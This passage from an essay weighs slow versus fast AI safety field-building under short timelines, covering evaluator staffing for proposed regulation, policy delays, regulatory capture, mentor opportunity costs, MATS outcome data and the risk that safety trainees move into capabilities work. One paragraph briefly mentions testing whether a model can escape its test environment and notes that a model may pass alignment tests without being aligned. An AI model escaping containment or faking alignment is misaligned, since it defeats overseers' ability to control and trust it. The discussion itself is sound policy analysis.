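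Their practical test is more convincing. They approached 97 companies, received 20 applications and gave eight companies a three-day trial in the summer of 2025. Each company had to build a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model in stages and fit it into an existing set of tests. Three companies scored above 90%, and another two earned a conditional recommendation. At least some consultants can therefore do demanding safety engineering without years of specialist training.

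But someone else had designed the task. Even highly competent firms wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to decide what the work should achieve. If one such person can direct six consultants, a staff of 180 would include about 26 such leaders. Field-builders would then do better to train or recruit a few dozen leaders than to fill every post with a graduate of a safety programme.

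Security auditors could do much of the rest. They already test whether a company's controls work, and an experienced auditor could probably learn within months to check whether a model can escape from its test environment. They would be less useful for judging whether a model that passes its alignment tests is actually aligned. That work is hard to supervise, and a certificate from an auditor who can't do it might give people false reassurance.

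AI could also reduce the number of people needed. In the consultancy trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 failed all 16 of their attempts, and Schons and colleagues concluded that AI couldn't replace good consultants. That conclusion is out of date, since Claude Opus 5.5 has beaten human experts at choosing experiments. By the time SAFE took effect, AI might run most of the tests, leaving people to decide which tests matter and to take responsibility for the verdict. Choosing whose AI to use would be awkward, because the best evaluator might be a model made by the company under examination or by its main rival.

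Evaluators also need politicians' trust, which some safety organisations have trouble getting. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism. A government that worries about those ties may prefer a consultant or security auditor to someone who knows more about alignment.

### Whether newcomers could be ready

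Newcomers can't help meet the accord's December deadline, but they could be ready for SAFE. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, most of its provisions would take effect at the end of 2028. Someone who completed a fellowship in 2027 could have a year's experience by then, but a student who began a doctorate that autumn would still have four years left.

The doctoral student might still find a job later, because a regulator has to replace people who leave. If evaluators stayed three years on average, a staff of 180 would need about 60 new hires a year. A permanent regulator could therefore employ people who took longer to train, provided human evaluators are still useful in 2032. That is doubtful on short timelines, where the first group of evaluators would matter most.

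Someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would think even the fellow arrives late. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay SAFE's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt development, so the experts advising on when to use them would have to be trained already.

### What a delay of months can do

A single 90-day wait would barely help a five-year project. On Toby Ord's probabilities, it would lower the chance that transformative AI arrives before the project is finished from 20% to about 19%. The actual delay might be shorter than 90 days, since a company could spend the wait using older models to collect data and plan its next training run.

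A short delay in AI progress helps quick training programs more than long ones. Suppose a fellow becomes useful at the end of September 2027 and AI overtakes human safety researchers three months later. A 90-day delay would double the fellow's useful working time, but a doctoral student who had just started would gain none. Someone who expects only brief slowdowns therefore has more reason to fund fellowships but little extra reason to fund doctorates.

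In the earlier example of a four-month takeoff with 20 generations of AI, applying Amodei's wait to every generation would add 1,200 to 1,800 days, so the takeoff would last between 3.6 and 5.3 years. Evaluators would have two or three months to assess each generation instead of about six days. If the takeoff began in autumn 2028, it would end between mid 2032 and early 2034, so a doctoral student who started in 2027 might have a year or more of useful work.

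However, the wait is meant for models much stronger than the last. If only five of the 20 generations counted, the takeoff would last 14 to 19 months. Companies would have a reason to avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps, so whoever defined "much stronger" would largely determine how long the slowdown lasted.

SAFE could produce a longer delay. It would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Suppose transformative AI is three years away at full speed when the law passes, and CAISI halves the rate of progress as soon as its powers take effect 18 months later. The remaining 18 months of progress would then take three years, so transformative AI would arrive four and a half years after the law passed. A student who began a five-year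 doctorate when the law passed would still finish six months too late. If the limit applied from the first day, transformative AI would take six years and the student would have a year to contribute.

A longer slowdown probably requires an agreement between countries, because developers elsewhere could otherwise catch up. If the United States and China held back superintelligence until 2040, as in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a student who graduated in 2032 would have up to eight years to work on safety or verification. Such an agreement would suit slow field-building better than any of the American measures, but it would need inspectors from its first day. That is a reason to start preparing now, as RAND advises, even though nobody knows whether the two governments will agree.

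### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. An established AI company can easily afford evaluators and risk assessments, while the same requirements might put a new competitor out of business. If that happened, the public would have fewer companies to choose from and a large compliance industry, but the companies would be no safer.

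Some evidence supports the suspicion that companies write rules to suit themselves. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might even have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim objects that Anthropic wanted too little regulation, while Sacks worries that it wants too much, but both are reasons not to let a company draft the law that governs it.

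The charge fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Mandatory paperwork could favour large companies, although lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small ones. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original FRONTIER Act set different requirements for developers of different sizes. The 60-to-90-day wait and a government power to block leading companies' training runs are harder to explain as self-interest, since both would hurt those companies most and give their rivals time to catch up.

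Sacks does not oppose all oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that he praised the companies that signed the accord for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Self-regulation on the accord's terms still needs competent auditors, so some demand for them will remain even if every bill in Congress fails. But a company that hires an auditor voluntarily can choose a lenient one, and it has less reason to pay for expertise that might delay its next model.

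## What slow field-building displaces, and the harm it may do

A slow field-building project uses mentors' time, trainees' working years and money, and some of these are much scarcer than others. Its opportunity cost is the value of the best thing people could have done with them instead. For example, the people who could supervise doctoral students are often the people who could be doing urgent research. Similarly, when a regulator hires an experienced safety researcher, another team loses one.

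### Mentors, working years and money

Mentors are the scarcest resource. MATS, a 12-week fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that organisations have too few senior people to supervise the junior researchers who want to join. More funding doesn't quickly solve this, because each mentor can supervise only a few people well.

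Because of AI, an hour that a senior person spends teaching displaces more direct work than it used to. According to the same interviews, senior engineers get much more out of AI agents than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code without noticing. The organisations also expect to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years.

AI safety has plenty of newcomers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what the field lacks, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. But each newcomer has a limited number of working years before AI overtakes human researchers. Someone who turns down a job on a safety team to start a doctorate gives up some of those years of safety work, while someone who would otherwise have joined a bank gives up none.

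Large funders are shorter of staff time than of money. MATS pays each fellow a $15,000 stipend and provides $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel, which is little by these funders' standards. Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, says that Coefficient Giving's team for recruiting and training people has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025, or about $14 million per staff member. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, who miss promising projects because they lack time to look at them. A new doctoral programme that takes weeks to assess could therefore displace other grants even at a funder with money to spare.

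### One day a week for five years

Suppose a senior researcher can set aside one day a week for five years, which adds up to one full year of work. They could spend it on their own research or on supervising two doctoral students. The comparison below is illustrative, and none of its numbers comes from data. It assumes that:

- one unit is what the senior researcher produces in a full year of direct research, so one day a week produces 0.2 units a year;
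- each student needs half a day of supervision a week for five years;
- each student produces nothing in the first year, then 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 units in years two to five, and 0.5 units a year after graduating;
- a unit is equally valuable whoever produces it and whenever they do.

Some of the students' output isn't extra, because without this supervisor they might have found another or joined a safety team. The table shows the total produced by the end of each period.

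| Use of the researcher's time | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct research | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Supervision, if all the students' output is extra | 0 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Supervision, if half is extra | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Supervision, if a quarter is extra | 0 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

If AI overtakes human researchers within three years, supervision can at best equal direct research. If it takes six years, supervision does better when more than a third of the students' output is extra, and if it takes ten, a seventh is enough. If AI tools doubled the senior researcher's output but didn't help the students, two thirds of the students' output would have to be extra for supervision to do better in the six-year case.

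The senior researcher could also spend the day on short fellowships. With two fellows in each of two cohorts a year, they would train 20 people in five years instead of two doctoral students. For the doctorates to be as useful, each would have to add about ten times as much as a fellowship. That is a lot to expect for the typical student, but it might be true for one who becomes a research lead. Some of the people MATS interviewed said that three months is often too short to tell who can work independently.

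### What critics would do instead

*Advice for AI safety university group organizers* recommends field-building that takes little time away from research, and does not tell groups to close. It says a student who already does impactful research should not give up full-time research to organise more events, but could run a reading group on papers they wanted to read anyway. Someone who could become an impactful researcher within two or three years should use the group to help them do so. The post also suggests that students answer government requests for comment on AI policy, which lets them test whether policy work suits them and might influence a decision.

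One former organiser goes further and regrets much of the time they spent starting an AI safety club in college. They think their direct work has achieved significantly more and that they should have started it sooner. This is one person's judgement, and the results of one's own research are easier to see than what a club's members did later. The organiser also observes that the most impactful careers to come out of university groups have often been the organisers' own. This may be because running a group is good training, or because ambitious students are more likely to run one.

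Bergal thinks the field makes the opposite mistake, and that many of the people METR, Redwood Research or Anthropic's safety teams are about to hire could do more good by starting or joining organisations that recruit and train others. The reasoning is that if you can bring an equally talented friend into the field by giving up a little direct work, the field gains the rest of that friend's career.

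Short timelines shrink this multiplier but don't necessarily remove it. If three years remain and you spend six months recruiting someone who then takes a year to become useful, you give up half a year of your own work and gain a year and a half of theirs. If the recruit needs a five-year doctorate first, you gain nothing. The multiplier is therefore a good argument for fast recruitment but a weak one for slow training, unless AI comes late.

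Bergal says that new people, including some university students, often do useful work in less than a year, but concedes that short timelines weaken the case for working with high-school students. One commenter expects that about half of the people who start in the next year will never catch up with AI at research. Another replies that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the danger, not through their research. That may be true, but it is a weak defence of programmes that mainly teach research.

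Bergal's main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. 60% listed a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers, and 25% listed a university group. Bergal warns that the team found some respondents through those same organisations and that the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. The survey also left out people who attended a university group and then did something else, so it can't be used to work out how much time groups spend for each person they influence.

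### Research done during training

Training only partly conflicts with research, because trainees do research while they learn. Anthropic reports that over 80% of the fellows in earlier cohorts of its four-month programme produced papers. MATS counts more than 150 papers by 446 fellows. It also reports that 87 prospective mentors requested a total of 223 fellows for its winter 2025 programme. Busy researchers would be unlikely to request that many if they expected fellows only to slow them down.

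In Bergal's essay, Ryan Greenblatt calls direct work and field-building complementary, and thinks people who do direct work should spend more time helping newcomers. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, compares Redwood, which mostly does its own research, with MATS. He finds it very unclear which approach has produced more safety research, but considers MATS at least competitive.

Some of the fellows' papers would have appeared anyway, since a mentor with a good idea might have written it up alone. The reply also works better for fellowships than for doctorates, because a fellow joins a project the mentor already wants done. A doctoral student may spend the first year on courses and later choose a topic the supervisor doesn't need.

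### What happens to trainees

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes. In its 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said they were doing alignment work. That figure includes 29% who were doing independent research, which can cover both funded projects and gaps between jobs. Only 72 people answered, 46% of the alumni from the first four programmes, so the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how many of the others were doing alignment work. MATS now says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives several reasons why the share might be lower across all fellowships, particularly short or remote ones.

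A second MATS survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, probably a little over a quarter of everyone MATS had trained. In the two newest cohorts, 33% and 40% of respondents reported a publication, compared with 64% to 100% in earlier cohorts, so even a fast programme takes time to show results. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people mentioned better skills and 30 mentioned a stronger CV. Better skills add to what the field can do, while a stronger CV may only decide which of two good applicants gets a job. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact because successful alumni are more likely to respond.

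It is much harder to find out what these people would have done without the programme. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. In *Impact Analyst* (2026), an advertisement for a job measuring the fellowship's impact, MATS admits that its understanding of that impact is still "more qualitative than it should be", although it directs tens of millions of dollars a year.

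MATS could learn more by following the people it nearly accepted. For summer 2026 it had about 2,200 applicants, made about 120 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list. MATS (2026) found that applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort, so many people on the waiting list are probably about as good as many who got in. If 80% of the fellows and 60% of the waiting list worked in AI safety two years later, the gap would be 20 points with a margin of error of about 14, so one cohort would be enough to detect an effect that large. But some of the 63 will join other fellowships, so the comparison would measure what MATS adds over the alternatives and would understate what fellowships achieve as a whole.

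All these figures are for programmes that last a few months. Funders of AI safety doctorates have to guess how many graduates will stay in the field and how many would have entered it anyway.

### How safety work could make things worse

Some critics think slow field-building could not only waste time and money but also bring dangerous AI closer. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, accepts much of this criticism, saying in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026) that "all safety work is capabilities work."

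The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and training rewards the first model for answers that the second rates highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI do what people want. It also turned models that continued text into assistants that follow instructions, which helped make ChatGPT a success and drew money and talent into AI. Kidd compares this to learning to steer a plane, because passengers want a faster engine once they trust the plane to land in the right place.

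Safety research can increase danger even if it doesn't speed up AI at all. Suppose a company will release a system only if the risk of catastrophe is below 5%. Its new system has a risk of 20%, so the company holds it back. Safety research then cuts the risk to 4%, the company releases the system, and the public's risk rises from zero to 4%. If the company would have released it anyway, the same research cuts the public's risk from 20% to 4%. On these numbers, the research does harm only if the company was more than 80% likely to hold the system back. A company in a race is unlikely to hold back that reliably.

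People trained for safety research can also cause harm by changing jobs. The skills a student learns by training and examining large models are ones any AI company would pay for. One commenter on Bergal's essay goes much further, arguing that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic resulted, loosely speaking, from earlier efforts to get people to care about existential risk. If that is right, those efforts may have done more harm than good.

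### How many trainees switch sides

In the 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents was working on AI capabilities, and MATS knew of two more who answered too late to be counted. MATS gave a less reassuring figure in a comment on Bergal's essay. In its longer-term career data, eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, which puts 11% of the two groups combined in capabilities. In a rough check of more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, about 4.5% were at frontier companies outside their safety teams.

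If a programme produces eight safety recruits for each capabilities recruit, it does net harm only if the average capabilities recruit does more than eight times as much harm as the average safety recruit does good. This assumes the programme caused both kinds of career. People who would have worked on capabilities anyway shouldn't count against it. The same commenter thinks one new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, but allows that the number might be ten. Either figure would easily justify MATS, but both come from someone who helps run the programme.

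Another commenter defends even a programme that sends half its trainees into capabilities work. In this made-up example, 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and the programme adds 500 to each group. If AI progress were proportional to the number of people working on capabilities, transformative AI that was three years away would arrive about seven weeks sooner. Safety researchers would still do about 43% more work before then, because there would be 50% more of them.

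The weakness of this defence is that it relies on averages. Most people who move to capabilities work will make little difference, but one who founds a leading company or invents a technique as useful as reinforcement learning from human feedback could outweigh the good done by hundreds of ordinary safety careers. Alumni statistics can't rule that out, because such people are too rare to show up in them.

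Kidd replies that someone else would soon have developed human feedback, and that the safety field was then too small to have made much use of an extra year or two. He is still undecided about whether the research was worth doing. His first point also reduces the credit the research can take for the method's benefits, since someone else would have produced those too. On the companies, Bergal replies that if earlier field-building gets the blame for them, it should also get credit for the movement that worries about catastrophic risk. Bergal thinks the world would be facing the danger more blindly without that movement.

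Nobody can test how AI would have developed without early safety field-building. But AI companies now have so much money and staff that a few more recruits probably matter less than they did in 2015. It is reasonable to think that past field-building may have done great harm, but that adding another ordinary safety fellow now does little harm.

In slow programmes especially, the harm can come before the benefit. A student two years into a doctorate may already know enough machine learning to be useful to an AI company but have done nothing for safety. If AI then seems close and the student leaves for a well-paid capabilities job, the project's retained share in the break-even formula is negative. Fellowships can select people who care about the risks, as MATS tries to, but university departments usually admit students on academic ability.

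Funders can reduce the problem by being selective about what they support. A commenter on Bergal's essay suggests asking whether a programme sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or for helping others understand the situation accurately. By that test, a doctorate on how to verify international agreements is safer to fund than one on making AI agents more reliable, even if both are described as safety research.

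### Who faces a real trade-off

The trade-off is greatest for experienced safety researchers who could finish something useful in the next two years. Those who expect AI to overtake them within about three years should usually turn down new doctoral students, but could still take fellows who would work on the same project. For a statistics professor who has never worked on AI safety, however, supervising a safety thesis mostly displaces another statistics thesis.

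Students with an offer of useful safety work now have to weigh it against a doctorate. For those who would otherwise take an unrelated job, a doctorate takes little away from AI safety, though it may take something away from the rest of the world. One of Bergal's commenters has met dozens of people in other worthwhile fields who seem to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills and interests. The world could be worse off if an experienced public-health worker spends five years retraining, even if AI arrives late.

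How much other work a grant displaces depends less on its size than on whose time it uses. The field is shortest of leading safety researchers, so paying one to leave a team and set up a doctoral programme displaces a lot. Hiring research managers displaces less because, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out, they don't need to be great researchers themselves. Before funding a slow programme, a funder should ask who will supervise the students and what those people would otherwise be doing.
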